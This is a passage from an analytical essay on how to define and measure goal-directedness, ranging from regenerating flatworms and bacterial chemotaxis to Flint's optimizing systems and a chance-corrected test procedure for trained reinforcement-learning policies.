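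Levin thinks that tissues like these pursue target forms as goals. Levin and Resnik give the fullest recent defence of this view in *Mind Everywhere* (2026). They define an agent as a system that can promote its goals, and say that it need not be conscious or even alive. A significant agent measures something, compares it with a setpoint and acts to reduce the difference. They say that a system has a goal whenever tools such as control theory and behavioural science let people predict and control it well.

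They require at least persistence and plasticity, so a thermostat qualifies but a chunk of granite doesn't. They list 26 characteristics associated with intelligence, from persistence up to morality. Flatworm tissue appears well above the thermostat, under "mental representation", because they think it stores a pattern of voltages that acts as a memory of what to build after an injury. Their definition also allows for failure, so an embryo has the goal of forming a child even if the pregnancy miscarries.

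They accept that chemistry underlies all of this, but they compare explaining regeneration only through chemistry to explaining a computer program only through the movement of electrons. They argue that thinking in terms of goals leads researchers to experiments they would not otherwise try, and lets them control tissue with very little effort. In one of their examples, a 24-hour treatment set off a year and a half of leg regrowth in a frog, without anyone having to direct each cell.

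I don't find the small effort very convincing by itself. A match can start a forest fire, and the fire needs no further instructions either. Growth that corrects itself when disturbed would distinguish the leg from the fire. Levin and Resnik seem to accept this, since they say only perturbation experiments can justify attributing a particular degree of intelligence.

A better example of goal-directedness is how flatworms respond to barium, which interferes with the movement of potassium through cells. In water containing barium, the worms' heads degenerate, and then the worms grow new heads that tolerate barium, by changing the activity of a handful of genes. Levin and Resnik describe barium as a completely novel stress for the worms. If so, evolution is unlikely to have supplied a ready-made response. But a goal does not explain how the cells find the right genes among thousands. They might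 use something like the random search in Ashby's homeostat, or a general response to stress that also works for barium.

### Gradients and attractors without goals

In *Biological agency* (2025), DiFrisco and Gawne argue that attributing agency to all organisms adds nothing to explanations based on mechanism and natural selection. The science writer Philip Ball complains in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that their target is too broad. DiFrisco and Gawne say supporters of agency believe that neither mechanisms nor selection can explain it, but Levin and Resnik say plainly that there will always be some physical mechanism. Several of DiFrisco and Gawne's objections still apply to Levin, though.

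One problem is that persistence and plasticity are too easy to find. Animals tend toward death from almost any starting point, but nobody thinks death is their goal. A marble settling into equilibrium raises the same problem.

DiFrisco and Gawne also object that we can't tell a system's goal from the outcome. If a stem cell dies instead of becoming a muscle cell, we could say either that it failed to differentiate or that it succeeded in dying. They argue that a goal can explain something only if it corresponds to a detectable feature of the system other than what the system ends up doing.

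They would replace talk of cellular "choices" with *multistability*, which means having several attractors in one system. Their example is the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which switches on the genes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. They say that calling this a decision adds nothing to a model of the two stable states and how the cell moves between them.

The flatworms behave much like a marble in a tray with two hollows. A single push moves the marble from one hollow to the other, and it then returns to the new hollow whenever it is nudged. The push changes where the marble ends up without changing the tray, just as the octanol changed the worm's form without changing its genome. So retargeting alone does not show that a system has a goal.

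DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the idea that goals in simple systems are a lesser degree of human ones. They point out that birds evolved from wingless dinosaurs, but that it isn't helpful to say those dinosaurs could fly a little. This is a good reason not to assume that a worm's tissue has human-like goals to a small degree. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to measure how well the tissue recovers from disturbances, because recovery does come in degrees.

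Even if something has a goal, it might not be the tissue. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test for whether something is a candidate for having goals. They imagine moving it to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce. Whole organisms usually pass, and so do many single cells. Organs and most tissues fail, because a surgeon has to connect them to the right blood vessels and nerves. Bourrat and Barron accept "the heart is for pumping blood" as useful shorthand, but think it is a mistake to attribute the goals of the whole to a part.

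On this test, the displaced jaw is a poor candidate for goal-directedness and the tadpole is a good one. The flatworm is harder to classify because even a thin slice can grow into a whole worm. The slice seems to be both a piece of tissue and a potential organism, so I think it would pass the test, while a slice of frog would not.

### A prediction that could separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that a two-headed worm will regrow two heads, so repeating that experiment won't show which is right. A more useful experiment would try to give the worm a target it has never had. If researchers could adjust the voltage pattern of an intact worm so that Levin's account predicts a head a third of the way along the body after the next cut, they could test that prediction, then repeat the test at two fifths, a half and so on.

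If the worm has only a few stable forms, most of these settings should lead to one of them, as a marble placed on the ridge between two hollows rolls into one or the other. If the voltage pattern specifies the target, the position of the head should change with the setting.

An ordinary gradient might also pass this test, because each cell could respond once to the local voltage and grow accordingly. Researchers would therefore need to move the new head without changing the voltage pattern. If the cells responded to the pattern only once, the head should stay where they put it, but if the tissue keeps comparing its form with a stored pattern, the head should move back or the worm should rebuild it in the right place.

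Passing both parts would be strong evidence for a stored target. It would also meet DiFrisco and Gawne's demand for a detectable feature, because someone could read the pattern before cutting and predict the result. Failing the first part would be less conclusive, since a thermostat with only two settings still has a setpoint. The experiment would also need much finer control over voltage than an octanol bath provides.

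The current interpretation goes beyond the evidence. Levin's group infers from the persistence of the two-headed form that bioelectric signalling stores at least part of the body plan. Rorot accepts that the experiments support a role for such signals, but says that treating cells and whole organisms as comparable information-processing agents is partly a stipulation.

Even a clear result might not end the dispute. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that organisms contain feedback mechanisms, and could describe the stored pattern as another one. But they equate biological goal-directedness with adaptation, and natural selection presumably did not favour growing a second head in place of a tail, so they would have to call the second head the product of an evolved mechanism that has gone wrong. Levin could call it the worm's new goal, and his description is more useful for predicting what a piece of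 the worm will grow into.

### Mistakes as a mark of goals

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that all goal-directed activities can be correct or mistaken, so whether the worm has gone wrong matters a good deal to their account. An animal makes a mistake when it eats something poisonous, unlike a marble that gets stuck on a ridge.

Hill and colleagues use blood clotting as their main example. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that blood normally meets only when a vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues call such a stand-in a *marker*. A fatty plaque in an artery can present the same sequence without any injury, and the platelets may then form a clot in the usual way and block the artery.

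Ernest Nagel's account of goals seems to imply that when an immune system attacks its own body, its goal is to destroy that body. Hill and colleagues reply to this objection that the goal is still to destroy infections. The attack is misdirected because the body's cells carry markers that the immune system can't tell apart from those of an infection.

A tester can produce a marker without what it normally indicates, as when a candle held near a thermostat gives a false reading of the room's temperature. In the frog embryo, the BMP signal near the organiser seems to act as a marker for having enough belly tissue. If an experimenter raised the signal only there, the organiser should stop making ADMP before enough belly tissue had formed, leaving the embryo with too little.

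An animal's body parts have to be right before it can use them. Hill and colleagues compare this with a bird's nest, which must be the right shape before it holds any eggs. Because the bird can't learn from the fate of the chicks while it is building, Hill and colleagues argue that it must work to an internal standard. In zebra finches, the male brings most of the material and the female modifies his work. The researchers predict that she uses such a standard to do so, though nobody has yet tested this. They likewise treat the correct assembly of bodily structures as an intermediate goal that the organism must reach before those structures can help it survive.

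Whether the two-headed flatworm regenerates correctly depends on the standard. If the standard is the form its tissue restores after each cut, two heads are correct and one would be a mistake. But if the standard is what helps a flatworm feed and reproduce, the worm makes the same mistake every time it regenerates. Cutting the worm shows only which form it restores. Finding out whether two heads are bad for it would require observing how it lives.

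## Measures of convergence

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, a tester needs a way to measure it. Lee and McShea propose one formula for persistence and another for plasticity. Both use a record of the paths something took and assume that its goal attracts it, lies outside it and stays in one place. The formulas can't score a rabbit running away from a fox, for example.

### Persistence and plasticity as numbers

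Something that moves at random will still move toward the goal some of the time. Lee and McShea correct for this:

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

Suppose something heads for the goal on a fraction P of its moves and chooses at random on the rest. If a share R of random moves end closer to the goal, then the share of all its moves that do so is P + (1 − P)R. Setting this equal to G/N, where N is the total number of moves and G is the number that end closer to the goal, and solving for P gives the score P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R). A random mover scores about 0, and one whose every move ends closer to the goal scores 1.

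R depends on the surroundings. On a grid that allows moves up, down, left and right, two of the four moves usually lead toward the goal, so R = 0.5. At an edge and level with the goal, only one of the three available moves does, so R is about 0.33. If 70% of the moves made lead toward the goal, persistence is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in the open. At the edge it is 0.37/0.67, or about 0.55, because chance would have produced fewer moves toward the goal there. In a corner, every available move may lead toward the goal. R is then 1 and persistence is undefined because the formula divides by zero. This is reasonable, since moving toward the goal is not evidence of persistence when no other move is possible.

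For plasticity, the comparison is with a straight line instead of with chance, because the lengths of random paths vary too wildly to be useful. (On an endless line, the average time that a random walker takes to reach a given point is infinite.) A tester plots the length of each path against its starting distance and finds the slope, S, of the best-fitting line through zero. Plasticity is

Q = 1/S

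Something that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds two metres to the path, the slope is 2 and the plasticity is 0.5.

### Bacteria in a channel and a finger on a plate

Lee and McShea first applied the formulas to recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel. A chemical that attracts the bacteria grew steadily more concentrated toward one end. Each bacterium swam straight, then tumbled into a random new direction, and it swam straight for longer when the concentration was rising. Every half second, the researchers checked whether each bacterium had moved up or down the channel, ignoring sideways movement.

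In most sections of the channel, about 52% of moves were toward the higher concentration. Chance alone would give 50%, so persistence was about 0.04. The bias is tiny but unlikely to be due to chance, because most sections had around 25,000 moves.

The channel had no natural endpoint, so the researchers picked one position as a goal line and measured the paths of the bacteria that reached it. Path length grew by about 1.4 units for each additional unit of starting distance, which gives a plasticity of 0.714. A second line, further up the channel, gave a plasticity of 0.502.

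In the other demonstration, one person searched for a heat source under a metal plate marked with a 17-by-9 grid. The person started at the centre and slid a finger along the grid lines until it was over the source. The researchers repeated this 40 times and moved the source between runs, so the starting distance to the source varied even though the starting point did not change.

Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances up to 12 grid units. It was highest within about four units of the source, where the person could usually feel the heat. Plasticity was only 0.176, because the path grew by almost six steps for each extra unit of distance.

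### Why the bacterium beat the person

The bacterium's higher plasticity does not mean it is better at pursuing goals. The chemical gradient ran the whole length of the channel, whereas the person had to search blindly until the finger was close enough to feel anything. Lee and McShea warn that comparing such different organisms in such different surroundings is not meaningful. They think it would make more sense to compare two related species of migrating bird, or successive generations of a floor-sweeping robot.

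The scoring also favoured the bacterium. The researchers measured the person's starting distance in a straight line but the path in grid steps. A source three units across and four up is five units away, but the finger needs at least seven steps to reach it. If every source had been on a diagonal, even a perfect searcher would have scored about 0.71. The bacteria could swim sideways without adding to their path length.

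The bacterium's two scores, a persistence of 0.04 and a plasticity of 0.714, are also hard to reconcile. If all its moves were the same length, a persistence of 0.04 would mean that it took 25 moves on average to get one move closer, which gives a plasticity of about 0.04. Long straight runs may explain part of the gap. Leaving out bacteria that did not reach the line during the recording may explain another part, since those would tend to be the ones on long, winding paths. Lee and McShea acknowledge that short paths were more likely to get into the data, but they see no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope. This seems too optimistic, because the further away bacteria start, the more likely slow paths are to be left out.

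This matters because the contrast between the bacterium and the person is their main experimental evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. Their thought experiment is more convincing. One person moves toward a goal in small zigzags, so nearly every move helps a little but the path is very long. Another mostly moves at random and occasionally dashes straight for the goal. The first has high persistence and low plasticity, and the second has the reverse.

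### What the scores leave out

Lee and McShea's formula for persistence does not require a deliberate push, and neither demonstration included one. But without a push, the delivery robot, which follows stored lists of moves, would score 1 for both persistence and plasticity if the lists contained the shortest routes. A tester could detect the robot's reliance on its lists by pushing it and scoring only the moves it makes afterward.

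The correction for chance can also be too small. Persistence was still mostly above zero when the person was too far from the source to feel its heat, and so couldn't have been heading for it. Lee and McShea explain that the person tended to avoid the edges and move into unexplored parts of the plate, which brings a searcher closer to a hidden source more often than random movement does. A better baseline would be to have the same person search a cold plate, then choose a target point and count how often the finger had moved toward it.

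Both scores also require the tester to know the goal already, because the goal determines which moves are good. Trying several possible goals and picking the one with the highest score helps only if the goals lie in different directions. A bacterium swimming up the channel approaches every line ahead of it, so its moves count equally toward all of them. The experiment used a chemical that *E. coli* cannot metabolise, and the scores would be the same whether the bacterium's goal was that chemical or the food that such chemicals normally indicate.

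### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) puts more emphasis on how robust the convergence is to disturbance. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction to a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The definition applies to a whole system, such as a robot together with the vase it is moving, so it doesn't require deciding which part has the goal.

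One of Flint's examples of an optimizing system is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put it back. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. A capped bottle of water, an example Flint takes from Daniel Filan, is not one either. The cap keeps the water in, but nothing would bring back a molecule that someone put outside.

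Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects:

- *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can cope if someone moves it to a different part of the road, but not if someone scrambles critical code in its memory.
- *Duality* is how cleanly the system divides into a part that does the optimizing and a part that it acts on. The robot and the vase divide easily. A tree does not.
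- *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change is enough to retarget the system. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

Flint gives no formula for any of these, and even robustness is hard to reduce to one number. Suppose an engineer adds a robot to make sure the ball reaches the bottom of the valley. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier, but one flipped bit in its code might make it carry the ball uphill. Whether the robot makes the system more robust overall depends on how much weight each kind of disturbance is given.

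Flint also suggests that retargeting a tree, for instance to grow leaves of a different shape, would require changing the genes in all its cells. The two-headed flatworms show that retargeting does not require this in every organism.

Refusing to divide the system can obscure what each part optimizes. Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person would earn nothing without it. Flint replied that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which part does the optimizing may have no answer. In a comment on the essay, Filan answered that the liver clearly optimizes the body's internal balance and clearly does not optimize income. A tester could support this by changing the person's blood sugar and then their income, since the liver will respond to the first change but not the second.

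### Checking the square-root program

Flint's first example is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The method is *gradient descent*: at each step, the program works out the slope at its current guess and moves a little way downhill. The slope here is 4x(x² − 2) and the program moves by 0.001 times the slope, so each step replaces x with

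x − 0.004x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it carries on from the new number and still converges. Flint writes that the starting guess can be any number whatsoever. The formula shows otherwise:

| Starting guess | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 |
| −1 | −1.414 |
| 0 | stays at 0 |
| 20 | −1.414 |
| 21.5 | 1.414 |
| 23 | grows without limit |

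Both 1.414 and −1.414 solve x² = 2, so the target set has two members. The slope is also zero at x = 0, between the two roots, so the program stops there and returns the wrong answer. Starting from 20, the first step overshoots to about −11.8, and the guess then settles on the negative root. Starting from 21.5, the guess overshoots twice and settles on the positive root.

The guess diverges if each step makes it larger in magnitude. This happens when 0.004x² − 1.008 is greater than 1, which means x² > 502, or x more than about 22.4 from zero. This limit depends on the step size, and with steps a tenth as large, the program would converge from almost anywhere within about 70.7 of zero.

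The program still satisfies Flint's definition, but its basin is narrower and its target set is larger than Flint described. Someone who tested it only with starting guesses between 1 and 10 would have seen every run converge on 1.414 and missed the second root and the edge of the basin.

Flint also wrote that an interrupted run, given time to converge fully, would produce exactly the same digits as an undisturbed one. When a commenter questioned the last digit, Flint conceded that most numerical algorithms are not quite that stable.

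### Criticisms of the definition

A later reviewer of *The ground of optimization* objects that its definition leaves out learning. The reviewer argues that an agent can steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we ignore this and talk only about optimization, the risks from AI fall into the same category as pandemics and runaway global warming, even though those need very different solutions.

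This is a good objection to using the definition for agents, though Flint did not claim that all optimizing systems are agents. Another commenter gave Ramana Kumar's example of adding a large black hole to a galaxy, which then converges on having an even larger one. Flint accepted that this was an optimizing system and said the definition was therefore not yet a very good account of agency. The reviewer's objection is also a reason to use harder tests than a push, such as the reversals that Ashby's homeostat could cope with.

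Other critics pointed out that some optimization has no trajectory. To minimize x² − 6x + 10, a program can set the slope, 2x − 6, equal to zero and solve for x = 3, without starting from a worse answer and gradually improving it. Flint asked why it was a problem for the definition to involve time. One critic replied that the task of finding a minimum can be stated without reference to time, so it would be surprising if optimization required it.

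The two kinds of program behave differently under disturbance. If someone overwrites the 3 with a 7 after the one-step program has finished, the 7 stays, whereas gradient descent would correct it. In this respect the one-step program is like the frog striking at a fly. Convergence is therefore evidence of continuing correction, but a system can be good at achieving things without continuing to correct.

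A goal may also have no target set. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever speed they reach. One commenter proposed replacing the target set with a ranking of states and defining an optimizing system as one that reliably moves up the ranking. Flint worried that a ranking could be invented after the fact to fit almost any system. A target set carries some of the same risk, but in both cases a tester can reduce it by writing down the target set or ranking before the experiment.

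### How the choice of states changes the answer

Whether the target set is small compared with the basin depends on how one describes the system. Suppose a program has 100 possible states and always ends in the same one. Adding ten on-off switches that do nothing except reset to "off" at every step multiplies the number of possible starting states by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 102,400, but there is still only one end state. The basin is now about a thousand times larger relative to the target set, although the program does nothing more of interest.

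The commenter who raised this problem suggested always using the simplest description of the system. But observers with different assumptions may disagree about which description is simplest.

Convergence is also difficult to measure when the sets are infinite. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that a square-root program may start from any positive number and end in a narrow range around the root, yet the narrow range contains as many numbers as the whole basin. A tester can compare lengths instead of counting, but lengths depend on the scale. The range from 1 to 10 is a tenth as long as the range from 10 to 100 on an ordinary scale, but the two are equally long on a logarithmic scale.

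The choice of description also affects whether disorder counts as a target. A hot spot in a metal bar spreads until the whole bar is the same temperature, wherever the spot began. Some commenters asked whether the bar is therefore an optimizing system, along with everything else that drifts toward higher entropy, or disorder. For the universe as a whole, Flint answers that almost all possible arrangements of matter are highly disordered, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin and the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

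That answer relies on counting arrangements of particles. Vigorously shaking a box of 100 coins will nearly always leave between 40 and 60 heads, however the coins started out. About 96% of all possible arrangements of the coins fall in this range, so the target set includes almost every arrangement. But if the state is just the number of heads, the range covers only 21 of 101 possible values, and the box seems to converge on a fairly small target. People usually describe a metal bar in the second way, by its temperatures rather than its atoms.

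Counting particles can also exclude too much. One commenter objected that, because entropy tends to increase, no closed physical system ever moves into a smaller set of arrangements, not even a sealed box with a mushroom growing in it. Flint suggests assuming an outside source of power, which works for a tree in sunlight, but then the system is no longer closed.

Lee and McShea's persistence score also depends on how the behaviour is described, because it changes with the interval between observations. A bacterium that makes independent moves of equal length, 52% of them toward the goal, has a persistence of 0.04. If a tester checks its position only after every 101 moves, much of the random movement cancels out, and the bacterium is closer to the goal than at the previous check about 66% of the time. The same behaviour then has a persistence of about 0.31. Scores are comparable only if the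 testers used the same interval.

Comparing the outcome with chance helps with some of these problems if chance means replacing the suspected agent's actions with random ones. The switches would reset and the coins would end up near half heads whatever the agent did, so the agent would get no credit for either. A marble would also get none, because it has no actions to replace. In Lee and McShea's formula, chance instead means that the marble itself moves at random, which is why it scores so highly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier definition of optimization, which Flint discusses, similarly depends on how unlikely an equally good outcome would be without the optimizer.

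But this comparison brings back the division between agent and surroundings that Flint wanted to avoid. It is hard to say what random actions would be for a tree. It is easy for a trained policy, because the network only outputs actions, and an experimenter can replace them with random ones.

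## Applying the test to a trained policy

An experimenter can also start a trained policy from the same state a thousand times and move it without injuring it, which nobody can do to an embryo. For a policy, the equifinality test becomes a procedure:

1. Choose the variables that describe the state, a candidate target set and a limit on the number of steps, and write them down before the first run.
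2. Start the policy from many states, including ones that training rarely or never used.
3. Displace the agent partway through some episodes, and restart the step count each time.
4. Move the target, or whatever marks it, and repeat.
5. From the same starts, run a policy that acts at random. Then replay the actions from the trained policy's earlier runs, whatever happens along the way.
6. Report success corrected for chance, start by start, and the boundary of the basin of attraction.

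Restarting the step count after moving the agent keeps the test fair. Without a restart, if the task takes four steps, the limit is four, and the experimenter moves the agent back to the start after two, even a perfect policy will run out of steps.

Choosing the starts can be difficult. For a robot arm with seven joints, most combinations of joint angles would put part of the arm inside another object. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) needed a wide range of starts to train simulated arms. They placed the arm at the goal, let it make 50 random moves and used the states it passed through as starts. They then repeated this from starts that the policy had partly mastered, to reach states further from the goal. Every start they found was physically possible. But the method finds only starts that random movement can reach from the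 goal, so a tester who uses it may miss the hardest ones.

### A corridor of five cells

Suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4. A wall blocks the left end, so a left step from cell 0 leaves the agent where it is. Cell 4 is the target, and the episode ends when the agent reaches it.

A random walker, which tosses a fair coin for each step, always gets there in the end. Let h(i) be the average number of steps it needs from cell i. It takes one step and carries on from one of the two neighbouring cells, so

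h(i) = 1 + ½h(i − 1) + ½h(i + 1)

Cell 0 has no left-hand neighbour, so its equation uses h(0) instead, which gives h(0) = h(1) + 2. Substituting this into the equation for cell 1 gives h(1) = h(2) + 4, and repeating the process gives h(2) = h(3) + 6 and h(3) = h(4) + 8. Since h(4) = 0, the walker needs an average of 8 steps from cell 3, 14 from cell 2, 18 from cell 1 and 20 from cell 0.

Reaching the goal eventually therefore shows nothing about a policy, and this applies beyond corridors. Florensa and colleagues assumed that random actions could lead from any of their starts to the goal. In any finite environment where that is true and the agent can't get trapped, a random policy eventually reaches the goal.

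A step limit makes arrival informative. Four steps are just enough to reach the target from cell 0:

| Start | Average steps for a random walker | Its chance of arriving within four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 20 | 0.0625 |
| Cell 1 | 18 | 0.125 |
| Cell 2 | 14 | 0.375 |
| Cell 3 | 8 | 0.625 |

From cell 0 the walker has to toss "right" four times in a row, which happens with probability (½)⁴ = 0.0625. The mean over the four starts is about 0.297.

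Suppose a trained policy arrives within four steps in 65% of its runs, with the runs divided equally among the starts. Lee and McShea's correction for chance gives

(0.65 − 0.297)/(1 − 0.297) ≈ 0.50

so the policy achieves about half of the possible improvement over chance. With 100 runs, the margin of error on this score is about 0.13 either way.

The step limit has to be tight because a random walker often reaches the goal by chance. It arrives about 74% of the time within 20 steps and about 96% within 50. A policy that arrived 65% of the time within 20 steps would therefore do worse than the random walker.

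### Choosing the baseline

An average over starting cells can hide differences in how often a policy arrives from each cell and how much it improves on a random walker. A policy that arrives 65% of the time from every cell does so only slightly more often than the random walker from cell 3, but about ten times as often from cell 0. Another policy could have the same average by always arriving from cells 2 and 3 but only 30% of the time from cells 0 and 1.

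Scoring each arrival in bits can give more credit for difficult starts. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to score an outcome as −log₂ p, where p is the probability of doing at least as well by default. An arrival from cell 0 has a default probability of 1/16, so it scores 4 bits, while an arrival from cell 3 scores only about 0.68.

But "by default" can mean several things. It might mean doing nothing. An agent that stands still never reaches cell 4, so the 65% policy scores 0.65 against this baseline. It might also mean a different kind of random behaviour, such as tossing the coin once at the beginning and continuing in that direction. A walker that does this reaches the target within four steps half of the time from every cell, and the policy's score falls to (0.65 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.30.

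A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that choosing the right default is basically the entire problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a score that ignores the surroundings credits the agent for results that are due to them. Using random actions as the default deals with this part of the problem, because the random policy is run in the same surroundings as the agent.

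They also help with another of the commenter's examples, in which one button produces the best possible world and the button beside it produces a taco. *Measuring Optimization Power* bases the score on the fraction of all states that are at least as good as the outcome, so pressing the first button gets an enormous score, although it is no harder to press than the second. If the default is to press a button at random, pressing the first gets one bit.

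Some critics also object that the score depends on a probability, since someone who already knows how an agent works won't be surprised by what it does. This matters less when the default is a random policy, because the chance of getting from cell 0 to cell 4 in four coin tosses is 1/16 for everybody, including the programmer.

Nobody can say in general which random policy is the right one to compare against, though. A cautious tester would try several that have no information about the target and report the score against the one that performs best. In the corridor, that score is 0.30 rather than 0.50. Trained policies often keep going in one direction for a while, and tossing a coin at every step imitates that poorly.

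### Two policies that only a moved mark can separate

We now paint a mark on cell 4 and compare two policies: a right-stepper, which always steps right, and a mark-seeker, which steps toward the marked cell, wherever it is.

Both policies reach cell 4 within four steps from every start. If someone shoves the agent back to cell 1, both return it to cell 4. Both get a corrected score of 1. More starts and more shoves won't distinguish them, because they take the same action in every cell.

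The tester can separate the mark-seeker from the right-stepper by moving the mark to cell 0, ending the episode there and putting the wall at the other end. This mirrors the original corridor, so the random walker still averages 0.297 from the four remaining cells. The mark-seeker reverses direction and scores 1. The right-stepper never reaches the mark, so it scores −0.297/0.703, or about −0.42. A policy that scores well below zero is doing much worse than chance, so it is probably heading somewhere else.

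The right-stepper still converges perfectly on cell 4 after the mark is moved. This shows that it isn't converging on the mark, but leaves open whether it has a goal. In a straight corridor, "always step right" and "get to the right-hand end" produce the same action everywhere. To tell them apart, a tester would need a corridor that doubles back, where reaching the right-hand end requires first stepping left.

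Erasing the mark provides another baseline. If a policy succeeds as often without the mark as with it, as the right-stepper does, the mark contributes nothing to its success. This comparison is useful because it preserves all of the policy's other habits, including any tendency to keep walking in one direction.

If the mark never left cell 4 during training, the two policies also look the same in the training record, which is how goal misgeneralization can go unnoticed.

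### Finding the edge of the basin

Suppose a policy steps right from cells 2 and 3, from which it always reaches the target, and left from cells 0 and 1, from which it never does. It succeeds from half of the starts, so its corrected score is about 0.29, which could be misread as a weak tendency to reach the target from any cell. A push from cell 2 to cell 1 is enough to make the policy fail permanently.

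Florensa and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained policies in the ordinary way, from starts spread over the whole region. The policies for one simulated arm put a ring on a peg about 10% of the time, and those for another inserted and turned a key about 2% of the time. These successes came from starts very near the goal, such as with the ring already on the peg. In a maze, some policies learned to reach the goal well from only one side. An average success rate of 10% could therefore mean a weak policy or a reliable one with a small basin of attraction, and the two would respond very differently to a push.

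Their training method suggests a way to find the edge with fewer runs. They estimated the probability of reaching the goal from each start and concentrated training on starts where it was between 10% and 90%. A tester could do most of the runs from starts in the same band, since starts above 90% are inside the basin, starts below 10% are outside, and the edge lies between them. Where chance affects the outcome, the edge is a zone, so the tester has to choose a cut-off probability and report it along with the step limit.

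### When the start stops mattering anyway

A policy can lose all trace of its starting state without converging on an end state. Once the tester fixes the policy, the agent and its environment form a *Markov chain*, in which the present state determines the probabilities of the next one. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani et al., 2026) defines a chain as *ergodic* if it can get from any state to any other and doesn't get trapped in a cycle. In a finite ergodic chain, the probability of being in each state settles to a value that doesn't depend on the starting state.

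The random walker shows this if cell 4 no longer ends the episode and each end has a wall. After 20 steps, a walker that began in cell 0 has about a 20.6% chance of being in cell 0, and one that began in cell 4 has about a 19.5% chance of being there. Both probabilities approach 20% as the walk continues. The starting cell then has little effect on where the walker is, yet the walker is about equally likely to be in any of the five cells.

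So the tester has to measure how concentrated the end states are. The usual measure is *entropy*,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the long-run share of time in cell i. It is 0 bits if the agent is always in one cell. The random walker spends a fifth of its time in each of the five cells, so its entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The right-stepper ends up in cell 4 and stays there, with an entropy of 0.

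The right-stepper's chain is not strictly ergodic, because it never gets from cell 4 back to cell 0. Baumann and colleagues explain that the start still stops mattering if every start leads into a single group of states that the chain never leaves, and the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period. The right-stepper and the random walker both meet this weaker condition, so checking whether the start stops mattering can't distinguish them.

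In some environments, the starting state eventually stops mattering under every policy. In the corridor it can still matter, because the policy that steps left from cells 0 and 1 and right from the others ends up at one wall or the other depending on where it began. But if the floor is slippery and one step in ten goes the wrong way, every policy can get from any cell to any other. Machado says in a reinforcement learning lecture that the starting state and any early decision then have only a temporary effect.

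On the slippery floor, even the policy with two destinations eventually spends about 80% of its time in cell 4, wherever it began. However, it takes about 110 steps on average to slip from cell 0 to cell 2. A tester who stopped after 20 steps would therefore usually see two separate end states, while one who waited for thousands of steps would see a single distribution. Both results are correct, which is another reason to report the step limit.

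Training logs also have this problem, though less obviously. Many reinforcement-learning tasks consist of short episodes, and the environment resets the agent at the end of each one. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a repeated series of such episodes has a unique steady distribution under any policy. A log that pools the episodes will therefore approach a steady distribution even if the policy is aimless. To test for convergence, the tester has to compare individual episodes that start from different states.

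Low entropy is also inconclusive, because the environment may cause it. When the right-stepper slips on one step in ten, its entropy is about 0.57 bits. If the floor is tilted so that nine steps in ten go right whatever the agent does, the random walker's entropy is also about 0.57 bits, but because of the slope. The tester should therefore compare each policy's entropy with that of a random policy in the same environment.

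High entropy can mislead too. A guard robot that paces back and forth along the whole corridor has an entropy of 2.25 bits, nearly as high as the random walker's. The robot repeats the same route exactly, but a tester who records only single cells will miss the pattern.

### Convergence without sensing

A system can also reach the same final state from every starting state without detecting its current state. *Synchronizing Automata and the Černý Conjecture* (Volkov, 2008) gives an example from manufacturing. Identical parts arrive on a conveyor belt, each with a bump pointing in one of four directions, and they must all leave with the bump pointing left.

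Number the orientations 0 to 3, where 0 is bump down and 1 is bump left. A high obstacle beside the belt gives every part a quarter turn, so 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, and 3 becomes 0. A low obstacle catches only parts with the bump down and turns them from 0 to 1. The belt carries the parts past one low obstacle, three high, one low, three high and one low:

| After | Possible orientations |
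|---|---|
| the beginning | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| one low obstacle | 1, 2, 3 |
| three high | 0, 1, 2 |
| one low | 1, 2 |
| three high | 0, 1 |
| one low | 1 |

Nine obstacles bring every part to the same orientation without a sensor. Mathematicians call a sequence like this a *synchronizing word* or *reset word*. The Slovak computer scientist Ján Černý described this four-state machine in 1964 and proved that no shorter sequence works. His version with n states needs (n − 1)² steps. The Černý conjecture, that no n-state machine with a reset word needs more than (n − 1)² steps, is still open.

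Volkov traces the idea back to a 1956 puzzle by Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat. Singing and laughter haunt a house, and each can be on or off. The owner can influence them by playing the organ or burning incense. Ashby gave a series of three moves that silences the house when both noises are on. The same moves work from every other combination, though it isn't clear whether Ashby noticed.

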